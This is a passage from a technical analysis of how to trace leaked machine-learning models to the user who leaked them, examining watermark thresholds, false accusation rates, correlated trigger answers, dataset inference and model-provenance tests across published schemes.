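A developer who can't make the watermark longer has to raise the threshold as the number of users grows, which misses more leaks. Suppose a thief fine-tunes a leaked copy, and this flips each of the watermark's 32 bits independently with probability 1/16, so that two bits are wrong on average. The developer can compare the share of such copies that still reach the threshold with the false accusation rates.

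| Matches required | False accusation rate, 1,000 users | False accusation rate, 100,000 users | Fine-tuned leaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.96% | 62% | 95% |
| 29 | 0.13% | 12% | 86% |
| 30 | 0.012% | 1.2% | 68% |
| 31 | 0.0008% | 0.08% | 40% |
| 32 | 0.00002% | 0.002% | 13% |

If the ten leaks in the screening example had this damage, a threshold of 31 would cut the expected number of false accusations from 9.5 to 0.008, but the developer would find only four of the leakers. A threshold of 30 looks like a better compromise. The developer would find nearly seven of the ten, with an average of 0.12 false accusations, and would miss a smaller share than the half that traitor-tracing researchers often accept. With 100,000 users on file, however, a threshold of 30 would produce about 12 false accusations in the screening, so the developer would need 31 and would miss most of the leaks.

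Using more bits raises the detection rate and lowers the false accusation rate. With 64 bits, a threshold of 56 and the same damage to each bit, the developer detects 98% of the leaks, and the overall false accusation rate for 1,000 users is about 3 in 10 million. This assumes the extra bits survive as well as the others, which is less likely if all the bits have to fit into the same few weights.

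The Stable Signature experiments show the trade-off. Fernandez and colleagues made 1,000 copies of their generator, produced 100 pictures with each, and simulated a larger customer base by adding unused signatures to the list they checked against. With 100,000 users and an overall false positive rate of one in a million, they traced 98% of unedited pictures to the right copy, but only 40% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. They never named the wrong user at this scale, because a threshold high enough to exclude unwatermarked pictures also excludes nearly all mix-ups between users.

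At this scale, the formula requires at least 46 of the 48 bits to match, and the edited pictures kept an average of 92% of their bits. If each bit had survived independently, only about 25% of the pictures would have passed, rather than 40%. More passed probably because the damage was uneven, with some pictures losing many bits and others hardly any. Assuming independence can therefore also lead a developer to misjudge how many leaks will be missed, though here the estimate would have been too high.

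Fernandez and colleagues argue that a 40% chance of being traced may still deter misuse, since someone who publishes three pictures would be caught about 80% of the time. That estimate is reasonable for real leakers if the three results are independent. But each additional picture the developer tests is another chance to accuse someone by accident, so testing three pictures makes a false accusation up to three times as likely as testing one.

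*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found the same effect in text. It simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 watermarked texts, then added users who had generated none. The share of texts traced to the right user fell as more users were added, again because the threshold for a match had to rise.

Investigators can avoid raising the threshold for every new user by first testing for a mark that all copies share, like FedTracker's common trigger set. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) does this for text, using some of the words only to show that a text is watermarked and the rest to identify the user. The paper's upper bound on false positives grows with the number of users when there is no shared mark, but adding one removes that dependence.

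For a model with 64 bits, the developer could use 32 as a shared mark and 32 for the user, with a threshold of 28 for each half. An unwatermarked model would pass the shared test about one time in 104,000, so the overall false accusation rate could not exceed that, even with a billion users. The developer would again miss more leaks, because a leaked copy has to pass both tests. With the damage assumed above, it would do so 91% of the time, compared with 98% if all 64 bits identified the user.

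## Why do unwatermarked models match more often than the chance calculation says?

The binomial formula assumes that the bits are fair and independent. This is exactly true when the developer reads the bits with a random secret table. For most other watermarks it is an approximation, and the real rate of false matches for a particular user can be many orders of magnitude higher than the calculated one.

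### A random table gives exact probabilities

In FedTracker, Shao and colleagues get each bit from the sign of a weighted sum of random numbers. The random numbers come from one row of the user's secret table, and the weights are the suspect model's scale factors $w$. Because the random numbers are independent draws from a bell curve, the sum for a stranger's model also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance $\sum_i w_i^2$. The sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the bit matches the user's fingerprint with probability one half, whichever value the fingerprint has there. Each bit uses a different row, and the rows are independent, so the matches are independent too and their number among 128 bits is exactly binomial.

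This argument assumes only that the factors in $w$ are not all zero and that the table did not influence them. The stranger may have used the same training data or the same network design, and the factors may follow any pattern, because all the randomness comes from the table. Each user has a separate table, which makes the users' tests independent and the formula for $N$ users exact. The argument works for any choice of fingerprints, including those that Shao and colleagues spread apart.

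FedTracker has no minimum score, but a developer who added one could trust the calculated rate. With a threshold of 100 matching bits out of 128, the calculated false match rate per user is about $5.5 \times 10^{-11}$. At that rate, with 50 users, about one in 360 million unwatermarked models would lead to an accusation.

The probability is calculated over random draws of the table, but a developer draws each table once and then uses it on every suspect model. Unrelated models can have similar scale factors, which usually start training at 1. Suppose two unrelated networks have factors that average 1 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two lists of factors is then about 0.92, and the same table gives both networks the same bit with probability $1-\theta/\pi$, or 87%. If user 5 matches the first network on 73 bits, the expected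 match with the second is about 71 bits instead of 64.

False matches therefore come in clusters. Most developers would never see one, but an unlucky developer might see the same innocent user matched to several unrelated models. The average rate over all developers still equals the calculated rate. But a second match for the same user is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly results from the same coincidence as the first.

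### A fixed extractor makes some users likelier to match

Many schemes use the same extractor on every suspect model. In the Stable Signature scheme of Fernandez and colleagues, one neural network reads 48 bits from any picture, and only the signature differs from user to user. If the developer draws signatures at random, each bit read from a given unwatermarked picture matches a new signature with probability one half. But each user's signature then stays fixed, and the extractor may read similar strings from most unwatermarked pictures.

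Suppose an extractor reads 32 bits, and each bit takes its usual value 80% of the time on unwatermarked inputs. If a match requires at least 28 bits to agree with a user's signature, the binomial formula gives a false match rate of 1 in 104,000. A typical user's signature agrees with the string of usual values in 16 places, which makes that user's false match rate far lower, about 1 in 8 million. But among 1,000 random signatures, about one should agree with that string in 25 places or more. A user whose signature agrees in 25 places has a false match rate of about 1 in 580, nearly 180 times the binomial rate.

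The formula gives the right false-match rate for the average user but far too low a rate for this one, who alone accounts for nearly a fifth of the false matches it predicts for all 1,000 users. If the developer doesn't draw the signatures at random, the formula's rate for the average user can also be wrong. A user whose signature happened to be the usual string would match one unwatermarked input in five.

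Fernandez and colleagues ran into this problem. They found that their extractor's bits for ordinary pictures were strongly biased and correlated with each other, and adding penalties during training did not cure it. They therefore corrected the output afterwards by a method called whitening. They ran the extractor on a set of ordinary photographs and calculated the average $\mu$ of its 48 raw outputs and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how each pair of outputs varies together. They then split this matrix into $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^{\top}$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal, and replaced the raw outputs $x$ with

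$$y = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

Subtracting $\mu$ centres every output on zero. Multiplying by $U^{\top}$ mixes the outputs into 48 new, uncorrelated ones, and $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ gives them all the same spread. The sign of each new output is the extracted bit. The correction fits into one extra layer at the end of the extractor. Fernandez and colleagues added this layer before fine-tuning any user's copy, so the copies learned to produce signatures that the corrected extractor can read.

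Whitening does not guarantee that the outputs behave like fair, independent coin flips. An output can average zero and still be positive most of the time, if its few negative values are large. Uncorrelated outputs can also depend on each other in ways that correlation doesn't measure. And whitening is fitted to a particular set of pictures, so it may work less well on others.

Fernandez and colleagues tested the corrected extractor on 5,000 unwatermarked pictures from their own image generator. Before whitening, the most biased bit came out as 1 in 95% of pictures. After whitening, the highest share of 1s for any bit was 68%, compared with 52% in a simulation with perfectly fair bits. The researchers suspect the remaining bias arose because generated pictures differ from the photographs used for whitening. Bias on generated pictures matters for tracing because an innocent suspect is likely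 to be another image generator.

They also compared 1.4 million photographs with ten random signatures. The false positive rate matched the formula almost perfectly, though it fell slightly below it for rates under one in a million. This is good evidence that whitening worked well enough for photographs. It is weaker evidence about any one user, because they averaged the rate over the ten signatures instead of giving a separate rate for each, and averaging over random signatures pulls the result towards the formula even when the extractor is biased.

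### One class for every strange input

In black-box tracing, the trigger inputs are often unlike anything in the model's training data, but a classifier still has to put each one in some class. It may well put similar inputs in the same class.

Suppose each of ten users has 100 trigger images that look like random noise and one target label, a different class for each user. The suspect model has no watermark and classifies every noise image as "frog". The user whose label is "frog" then scores 100 out of 100, and the other nine score zero. The developer would see the same scores if the "frog" user had leaked the model. Under the binomial formula, a given user has a $10^{-100}$ probability of getting a perfect score by chance, but with this model one of the ten users is certain to get one.

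The average score over the ten users is still 10%, as the formula predicts, so checking the average would not reveal the problem. The hundred queries provide no more evidence than one, because the developer could have predicted the last 99 answers from the first.

With 100 users and the same ten classes, ten users would share each label, and all ten "frog" users would score 100. A developer who names nobody when several users match, as Zhao and colleagues do, would avoid the false accusation. With ten users and ten labels, only one user matches, so that rule doesn't help.

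The photo app example has a milder version of this problem, since each user's triggers are 100 images of the same digit. If the stranger's classifier puts all the threes in one class, all the sevens in another and so on, with no connection to the users' target labels, each user has a 1-in-10 chance of a perfect score. The binomial formula put user 7's risk at $6 \times 10^{-78}$. The probability that at least one of the ten users gets a perfect score is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

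Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues draw a separate random label for each user and image, which has the same effect as a random table. A model that classifies every image as "frog" would match about 10% of each user's labels, because the labels themselves are random.

Some results in *DeepTracer* fit this explanation. The paper compared its scheme with older ones and tested each trigger set on an unwatermarked classifier. One older scheme uses abstract art with varying target labels, and another uses unrelated pictures that all have the same label. With ten classes, guessing would match the target labels 10% of the time on each trigger set.

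| Trigger set | Unwatermarked model for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | Unwatermarked model for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract art, varying labels | 9.66% | 12.62% |
| Unrelated pictures, one label | 18.56% | 1.10% |

Scores with varying labels are close to 10%, while scores with a single label are nearly twice that on one dataset and about a ninth of it on the other. With 2,000 triggers, a score of 18.56% would be 371 matches, almost 13 standard deviations above the expected 200. There are only two datasets, but a gap this large is hard to explain by independent guesses.

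Bias can also protect innocent users. In *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, Guo and Potkonjak (2019) used ordinary photographs with a few altered pixels as triggers, and placed the pixels where an unwatermarked model would tend to ignore them. Such a model recognised the photographs and gave the owner's wrong labels for only 1.08% of them, again with ten classes. They warn that a more prominent pattern could cause false positives in other people's networks, while a fainter one would be easier for a thief to remove.

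### How many independent queries is a trigger set worth?

Guo and Potkonjak use the binomial formula to calculate the probability that a model passes the test, "assuming independence between the classification of each trigger image". They point out that the proof of ownership is inconclusive if unwatermarked models have a high average match rate. But correlation between the answers can make the calculation wrong even when the average match rate is low.

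Let $q$ be the probability that an unwatermarked model gives the user's output for one trigger. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two triggers across unwatermarked models, so that $\rho = 0$ means a match on one trigger is no guide to the other, and $\rho = 1$ means they always match or fail together. The variance of the total over $n$ triggers is the sum of $n$ separate variances, each $q(1-q)$, and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each $\rho q(1-q)$:

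$$\text{variance} = nq(1-q)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

Correlation inflates the variance by the factor in square brackets. Dividing $n$ by this factor gives the effective number of queries, which is the number of independent queries that would measure the match rate equally well.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance factor for 100 queries | Effective number, 100 queries | Effective number, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
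| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.01, 100 queries give only about as much information as 50 independent ones. Sending more queries of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent queries can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, a million triggers give no more information than ten independent ones.

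The effect on false accusations is much larger than the effect on the variance. With 100 triggers, a threshold of 50 matches, an average match rate of 10% and independent answers, an unwatermarked model reaches the threshold with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-24}$. If the match rate instead varies between unwatermarked models with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points ($\rho = 0.1$), and follows a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the probability rises to 0.4%, or about 1 in 240. The exact figure depends on the shape of the distribution, but no plausible shape gives a probability close to $6 \times 10^{-24}$.

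A developer needs many unwatermarked models, preferably trained in different ways, to estimate $\rho$. A single model is not enough because it has only one match rate for each trigger set.

### When different triggers test the same thing

Similar triggers also make users hard to tell apart, as Yu and colleagues found when they tried two simple designs before developing DUW. They trained copies for 100 users on CIFAR-10, with a patch of 4 by 4 pixels as each user's trigger. In one design, the patch was random noise. In the other, 5 pixels had the value 0 and 11 had the value 1, arranged differently for each user. The target label was the last digit of the user's number, so ten users shared each label. Over four rounds of adding the watermarks, at least 89% of users had a collision with one design and at least 87% with the other.

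These percentages are the share of copies traced to the wrong user. They do not count collisions as Yu and colleagues define them, which requires a model to pass more than one user's test. If the test could recover only a copy's target label, the developer would have to guess among ten users and would be wrong 90% of the time. Both results are close to 90%.

Yu and colleagues also report that 87.5% of the users named in error had the same target label as the true leaker, but this percentage comes from a very small sample. Of the ten copies they list from one trial with noise patches (those of users 90 to 99), eight were traced to the wrong user, and in seven of these cases that user had the leaker's target label.

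In all seven accusations, the accused was the lowest-numbered of the ten users with the same label, a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. User 90's copy was traced to user 0, user 91's to user 1, user 93's to user 3, and so on. Most likely, several of the ten users had exactly the same top score and the software chose the first in the list. If so, the patches gave almost no information about which of the ten had leaked the copy.

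Making the triggers more distinctive was not enough. Yu and colleagues also tested DUW's encoded trigger images without the decoder, going back to ten shared labels. After one round of adding watermarks, they traced only 6% of the copies correctly, compared with 100% when the decoder gave every user a separate label.

All these experiments used watermarked copies, so 89% and 87% are not false accusation rates for unwatermarked models. The developer had trained every copy to react to a small patch, and a model trained by someone else might not react to it. But the users' tests would still depend on one another. If ten users have similar patches and the same label, their tests all measure whether the model gives patched images that label. An unwatermarked model that did so for reasons unrelated to watermarking would match all ten users.

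DUW avoids such collisions by giving each user a separate target label, but that does not help with an unrelated model. If that model represents all the unusual trigger images similarly, the decoder will turn most of them into the same key, perhaps user 37's. User 37 would then have a success rate near 100% and everyone else a rate near zero, as in the "frog" example. This is an inference, because Yu and colleagues measured these rates only on watermarked copies, but it shows that a wide gap between the top two users does not prove a leak.

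### DeepTracer's independence argument

*DeepTracer* presents a way to check ownership rather than identify users, but a tracing scheme could easily copy the reasoning in its proof of a low false positive rate. For CIFAR-10, each trigger combines shrunken pictures of an airplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, and the target label is "frog". The developer claims ownership of a suspect model if it classifies at least 20% of 2,000 such images as "frog".

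The proof has three steps:

1. Someone else would have to choose the same four classes and the same target label to teach a model this watermark by accident. With $K$ classes, the probability is at most $1/\left(K\binom{K}{4}\right)$, which is 1 in 2,100 for ten classes.
2. An unwatermarked model has therefore not learned the watermark, so its answer to each trigger is nearly random and hits the target label with probability $1/K$.
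3. The 2,000 answers are independent trials, which makes a false claim practically impossible under the binomial formula.

The first step is reasonable if other developers choose their classes at random. The second doesn't follow, because there is no reason to expect a model that has never seen such a combination to output a random class. It probably outputs one of the four classes in the picture, which helps DeepTracer because "frog" is not among them. The developer also runs the triggers through an unwatermarked model and picks as the target label the class to which that model gives the lowest probability. The real probability of a hit is therefore probably well below one in ten for most models.

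The third step is the weakest. All 2,000 triggers have the same layout, the same four classes and the same target label, so a model that labels one of them "frog" is more likely to label the others "frog" too. With an average match rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 triggers would be equivalent to about ten independent ones. Under the same beta distribution as before, about 14% of unwatermarked models would pass the 20% threshold, while the proof gives a probability below $10^{-38}$.

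The paper's tests contradict the formula. If an unwatermarked model made 2,000 independent guesses, each with a one-in-ten chance of matching, it would almost always score between 8% and 12%. The reported averages for models trained in different ways ranged from 0.04% to 7.64%. All were below the expected range, which lowers the risk of accusing innocent developers, but the highest was nearly 200 times the lowest. Independent guesses with the same chance of matching can't produce that spread.

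The scheme's low rates come from the choice of label and from a filter that discards any trigger for which an unwatermarked model gives the target label. The filter guarantees a score of 0% on the model used for filtering, so the evidence that the scheme rarely makes false claims comes from the results on other models. The proof adds little to it, and a developer who copied the formula without choosing the label carefully would have no protection against false claims.

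### Can averaging leave traces of many users' marks?

The exact calculation for random tables is valid only if the suspect model's weights are independent of the tables. In federated learning, the developer's own averaged model may break this condition. In the scheme by Shao and colleagues, for example, the server produces that model by averaging copies that all had a fingerprint.

How much survives depends on how quickly training wears the fingerprints away. Let $s_t$ be the strength of user $k$'s fingerprint in the shared model after round $t$, from 0 for no trace to 1 for full strength. The server restores it to 1 in user $k$'s copy, while the other copies keep strength $s_t$. Training then removes a share $e$ of it from every copy, and user $k$'s copy has weight $v$ in the average. If the fingerprints don't interfere with each other, the new strength is

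$$s_{t+1} = (1-e)\,[\,v+(1-v)s_t\,].$$

With ten equally weighted users, each fingerprint's trace reaches 65% strength after ten rounds and over 99% after 50 if training removes none of it. The strength levels off at 47% if training removes a tenth of each trace per round, and at 9% if training removes half. These figures are inferences from how the scheme works, and no experiment described here has measured the traces in an averaged model.

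Shao and colleagues cite a proof that one list of weights can hold every user's fingerprint if the total number of bits is no larger than the number of weights. Ten users with 128 bits each need 1,280 bits, which is fewer than the 2,560 scale factors in the last stage of a standard ResNet-18 network alone. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues recommend using more bits than weights, but that is probably not enough. Wendel's theorem, a result in geometry, implies that even with twice as many bits as weights, a list of weights that gives all the right signs for random tables still exists half the time. Averaging may not find such a list, even when one exists.

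Shao and colleagues offer some indirect support, because they put the fingerprints in the deeper layers, where they expect aggregation to be less likely to erase them. Traces from averaging could also explain why counting matching bits identified only 7 of 30 copies on ResNet-18, since ties would be common if every copy matched many users' fingerprints almost perfectly. But then the method should also have failed on that network with 10 or 20 users, and it did not.

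The results for DUW suggest otherwise, at least for small groups. Yu and colleagues also add watermarks in every round and average the returned copies. With 40 users, the second-highest success rate for a copy was about 0.1% on average, so other users' marks left hardly any visible trace. It rose to about 2.5% with 400 users and 9.5% with 600. Either accumulated traces or the difficulty of fitting hundreds of keys into the same images could have caused this increase. Yu and colleagues tested the users' copies and not the averaged model, and a user's own fresh watermark could easily hide weaker traces of the others.

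Under the highest-score rule, the developer accuses a user even when a hacker stole the averaged model from the server. If strong traces remain in that model, the developer might tend to accuse whoever contributed the most data, because users with more data usually get more weight in the average. If training removes half of each trace per round, a hospital that supplies 30% of the data would leave a trace of about 23% of full strength, compared with 5% for a clinic that supplies 5%. Xu and colleagues' scheme should avoid this problem because it leaves the watermarked weights out of the average.

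## Can a leaked copy be traced if it never carried a user-specific watermark?

If $K$ users received exactly the same file, the file holds no evidence about which of them leaked it. Any test on the leaked file gives the same result whoever the leaker was, so a rule that must name someone picks a name unconnected with the leaker. If all $K$ users are equally likely to have leaked the file, the rule is wrong with probability

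$$\frac{K-1}{K},$$

which is 90% for ten users and 99% for 100. A better score or more queries can't reduce this.

Evidence from outside the file can help trace a leaked copy that never carried a user-specific watermark. The developer's access logs might show that only two of the ten users had downloaded the file before it appeared online, which cuts the error rate of a random guess to 50%. In federated learning, if the leaked file is the model from round 40, the developer can rule out users who did not receive the model in that round.

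Logs can also provide evidence against one user. Suppose they show a large transfer from user 3's account to an outside address the night before the leak, and such an entry is 50 times more likely if user 3 is the leaker than if someone else is. The probability that user 3 leaked the file then rises from 10% to 85%. But the factor of 50 is a guess, and a hacker with user 3's password would leave the same entry.

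### Using the users' own data as a mark

Users' copies of a model often come to differ without any deliberate marking. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own scans changes the weights in a way that no other hospital would exactly repeat. If the hospital then leaks the fine-tuned version, its data might reveal it as the source.

*Dataset Inference* (2021) introduced a test for a link between a model and a private dataset. A classifier tends to be surer of its answers on examples from its training data than on new ones. The test measures this by the prediction margin, the distance from an example to the point where the model's answer changes. With black-box access, it works as follows:

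1. The owner adds noise to a private example in small steps, always in the same random direction, and counts the steps until the suspect model changes its answer. The owner repeats this in other directions.
2. The owner does the same with public examples.
3. A small network, which the owner has trained on the results from its own model, turns each example's step counts into a score.
4. The owner claims theft if the private examples have a significantly higher average score than the public ones.

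To trace a leak, someone would have to run this test with each user's data. In federated learning the developer doesn't have that data, so the users would have to run the test themselves or give the developer some examples.

### False positives from similar data

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, argue that the test also flags innocent models, if their makers used different data from the same distribution. They begin with the simple linear model from the original proof. Each example consists of a signal that gives away its label and $D$ noise values with variance $\sigma^2$. Training on $m$ examples makes the model memorise some of their noise, which raises their average margin by $D\sigma^2$. An independent model has no such gap on average, so the best threshold is halfway, at $D\sigma^2/2$. If the owner tests $k$ private and $k$ public examples,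 an independent model exceeds the threshold with probability

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

A large $D$ would make this probability small, but Szyller and colleagues assume a weak signal (of length at most $1/\sqrt{m}$) and strong noise ($\sigma^2 > 1/(10\sqrt{m})$). Under these assumptions, the model's accuracy can reach 99.9% with $D = 10$ but is at most 62% with $D = 1{,}000$, so a useful model needs a small $D$. With $D = 10$ and 50,000 training examples, the false positive rate is 49% after revealing ten private examples and 31% after revealing 10,000. Revealing all 50,000 would still leave it at 13%.

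The second theorem considers two neural networks with the same structure, trained on separate data from the same distribution. With probability at least one half, their expected margins on any example differ by at most a small $\epsilon$. Szyller and colleagues conclude that the test produces false positives at least half the time, however many examples the owner uses.

The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. It compares two models on the same example, while the test compares two sets of examples on the same model. If the private and public examples come from the same distribution and the independent model has seen neither set, its average margin should be the same for both, so a large sample would show no gap.

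The experiments are better evidence. Szyller and colleagues randomly split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two halves. They trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other. The public examples were the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's separate test set. They did the same with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives the averages of five runs, each with ten private examples. The gap is the difference in average score between private and public examples, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

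| Model | Gap, CIFAR-10 | p-value | Gap, CIFAR-100 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 1.62 | $10^{-18}$ | 1.80 | $10^{-30}$ |
| Independent model, other half of the data | 1.14 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.32 | $10^{-2}$ |
| Model trained on the public examples | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the test wrongly flags the independent model on both datasets. The CIFAR-100 result is much weaker, and the test would not have flagged that model at a cutoff of 0.001. The last row shows the kind of innocent model used in the original evaluation. It makes the test look safer than it is, because a model trained on the public examples has memorised them and is more confident on them than on the private ones.

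Using more private examples, up to 100, made the false positives more significant. In the linear model, more examples reduce the error because it comes from chance variation in a small sample. The false positives in the experiments must therefore have a different cause, one that affects private examples in general.

Szyller and colleagues attribute the false positive to the similar margins of models trained on the same distribution. But an independent model can be more confident about the private examples than the public ones only if the private examples more closely resemble its training data. The owner's half and the independent half both came from CIFAR-10's training set, while the public examples came from its test set. Even a slight difference between those sets could produce the gap in confidence. Repeating the test with public examples from the training set would check this explanation.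 Under either explanation, the test wrongly flags the independent model as a copy because its training data resembles the owner's.

Szyller and colleagues tried two fixes, and neither worked. They added some of the independent party's images to the public examples used to train the scoring network, but the independent model's p-value was still about $10^{-11}$. When they increased the scoring network from two layers to four, the p-value was still about $10^{-7}$.

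For language models, *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) explicitly requires that the private and comparison texts come from the same distribution and that the owner keep the comparison texts secret. If the comparison texts were newer than the private ones, for example, a model might predict the private ones better just because its own training data was also older.

An owner can rarely be sure that nobody else has similar data. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022), which reported the same false positive on halves of CIFAR-10, gives the example of two companies that buy data from one vendor. The vendor generates a separate synthetic dataset for each client, so the two datasets share no examples but have the same characteristics.

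Similar data could cause both kinds of false accusation in tracing. Suppose hospitals 3 and 7 use the same scanner and treat similar patients. If hospital 3 leaks its fine-tuned copy, the test may also flag hospital 7, and accusing hospital 7 would be a wrong-user error. If another hospital with the same scanner never had a copy, its own model could still test positive for both hospitals 3 and 7, causing a wrong-model error.

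### Comparing a model's answers with those of its parent

Other tests look for a link to a parent model instead of a dataset. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parents and a set of unrelated control models. They count how often the suspect's next token (a word or part of a word) matches each other model's. If the suspect agrees with one possible parent significantly more often than with every other model, they conclude that it descends from that parent. On two benchmarks with over 600 models in total, 90–95% of these conclusions were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the real descendants.

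Nikolić and colleagues set the significance level at 5%, but this limits only the errors due to the random choice of prompts. Two medical models can agree unusually often because they do the same job, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't put a theoretical limit on errors from this kind of similarity. As in dataset inference, more queries can make an innocent similarity statistically significant. On the larger benchmark, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77%, but the share of correct conclusions fell from 95% to 92%.

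The choice of control models matters more. With only four controls chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the conclusions on that benchmark were correct. A coding model will appear to be derived from another coding model if none of the controls writes code.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear false positive involving two models from Pythia, a family of language models published with full details of their training. The two 1.4-billion-parameter models were trained separately, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates. They gave the same token 79.8% of the time, while the first model and a fine-tuned version of it agreed only 77.1% of the time. The similarity test gave the two independent models a p-value of about $10^{-5}$, wrongly suggesting that they were related.

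In *CoTSRF*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) compare how models reason step by step and report no false positives. They repeated the test 100 times for each source model, but with only a handful of unrelated models. A test that wrongly flagged half of all unrelated models would still flag none in a sample of four about 6% of the time.

### Descent tests with exact p-values

Similar data can't cause a false match if the test looks for traces of a random choice that only the developer made. Watermark tests get exact probabilities from a random secret table in the same way. But every model's training already includes random choices, so tests that look for traces of those choices also work on models that nobody marked.

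*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the random weights from which training starts. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, but fine-tuning leaves each neuron in its place. The test pairs each neuron in the developer's model with a similar one in the suspect model, then checks whether paired neurons tend to have the same position. If the models are unrelated, every possible pairing is equally likely, which gives an exact p-value. This requires the developer's training to treat all positions alike, but it holds however the other party trained the suspect model.

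Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design and identified all 69 related pairs. They also trained two models on the same data from different starting weights. The p-values at four stages of training ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, which gave no sign of a false match. The test requires the suspect model's weights, and a thief can defeat it by reordering the neurons, which causes a missed leak rather than a false accusation. A more robust version can still detect such copies, but its p-values are not exact.

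Kuditipudi and colleagues need only the model's outputs. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the training data, this leaves a trace of a random order:

1. The developer draws a random sample of training texts and finds the probability that the suspect model gives to each.
2. It divides each probability by that from an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easier to predict than others.
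3. It calculates the rank correlation between these ratios and the texts' positions in training.

An unrelated model's correlation differs from zero only by chance, whatever its training data. A real descendant's correlation is also small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the developer needs many texts to tell it from chance. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases.

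A p-value measures evidence against one null hypothesis, the assumption that no connection of the tested kind exists. The two tests have different null hypotheses.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Kuditipudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The two models started from independent random weights | The suspect model is independent of the developer's shuffled training run |
| Separate model, same data in a new order | Counts as independent | Counts as independent |
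| Model trained on the output of the developer's model | Counts as independent | Doesn't count as independent |

The last row matters when a competitor copies a model by training a new one on the original's answers. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a negative result is correct in that case, even if the developer considers the copying theft.

### Why descent does not identify the user

Neither null hypothesis refers to a specific user. If ten users hold copies from the same training run, a leak from any of them gives the same evidence against either hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues found that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Meta's Llama 2-70B. This is strong evidence of where the model came from, but it does not help identify who leaked it.

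A tiny p-value can make the evidence against a user look much stronger than it is. Suppose a suspect model has a p-value of $10^{-20}$ and the ten users received identical copies. An unrelated model would almost never match this well, but if the developer accuses user 3 without other evidence, there is still a 90% chance that the accusation is wrong.

A positive result may not identify the parent model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested four separate Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, against a single record of the order of the training data. All four matched, with p-values from about $10^{-23}$ to $10^{-184}$. A developer that reuses one data order for several products therefore can't tell from this test which one leaked.

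Descent tests are better suited to the ownership check that comes before tracing, since their false positive rate is known. To name a user, the developer needs a random choice that differs between users. The developer may already have one if it fine-tunes each customer's copy itself on separately shuffled data and records the order. It could then test the suspect model against each customer's record. With $N$ customers and a p-value cutoff of $p$, the probability of accusing an innocent customer is again at most $Np$, even if all the customers supplied similar data. This limit covers both wrong-model and wrong-user errors, because customer 3's leaked copy is independent of the order of customer 7's shuffled data.

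However, most customers may not have enough data. Reaching a p-value of one in a million takes about 2,300 texts if the correlation is 0.1, but about 226,000 if it is 0.01. In federated learning, users do the training themselves, so the developer would not have the training records.

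## How can the error rate be controlled when the chance calculation cannot be trusted?

In most tracing schemes, the binomial formula can put the false match rate far too low because the suspect model's answers are correlated. A developer who uses such a scheme has to find the null distribution another way. It can test models that never carried its watermarks, redesign the watermarks so that the formula becomes exact, or compare the users' keys with keys that it never issued. (A key here means everything needed to test for one user, such as a trigger set with its preset outputs, or a secret table with a fingerprint.)

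### Why a fixed percentage is a poor threshold

FedTracker's copies often fell below the 90% threshold that Zhao and colleagues set for every scheme, usually scoring about 87%. The comparison doesn't relate either figure to the scores of unwatermarked models, so it doesn't show whether 87% is weak evidence.

A score of 87% is very strong evidence. The score was probably the share of matching bits, because 21 of FedTracker's 22 published averages correspond to a whole number of matching bits out of the 1,280 in ten users' 128-bit fingerprints. For example, 87.34% is 1,118 bits. A copy with a score of 87% therefore matches about 111 of its 128 bits. Because FedTracker's tables are random, the binomial formula is exact, and it gives a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-18}$ that an unwatermarked model matches that many bits for a given user. The lower threshold of 100 bits (78%) considered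 earlier would have accepted these copies and still made false matches extremely rare.

For EmbTracker, the meaning of 90% depends on the task. The preset output on classification tasks is always class 1, so if the test sentences are evenly divided among the classes, an unwatermarked model should score about 50% with two classes and about 10% with ten. On question-answering tasks, the preset output is an invitation to click on a link, which an unwatermarked model would almost never produce. A score of 60% would therefore be weak evidence with two classes but very strong evidence in question answering.

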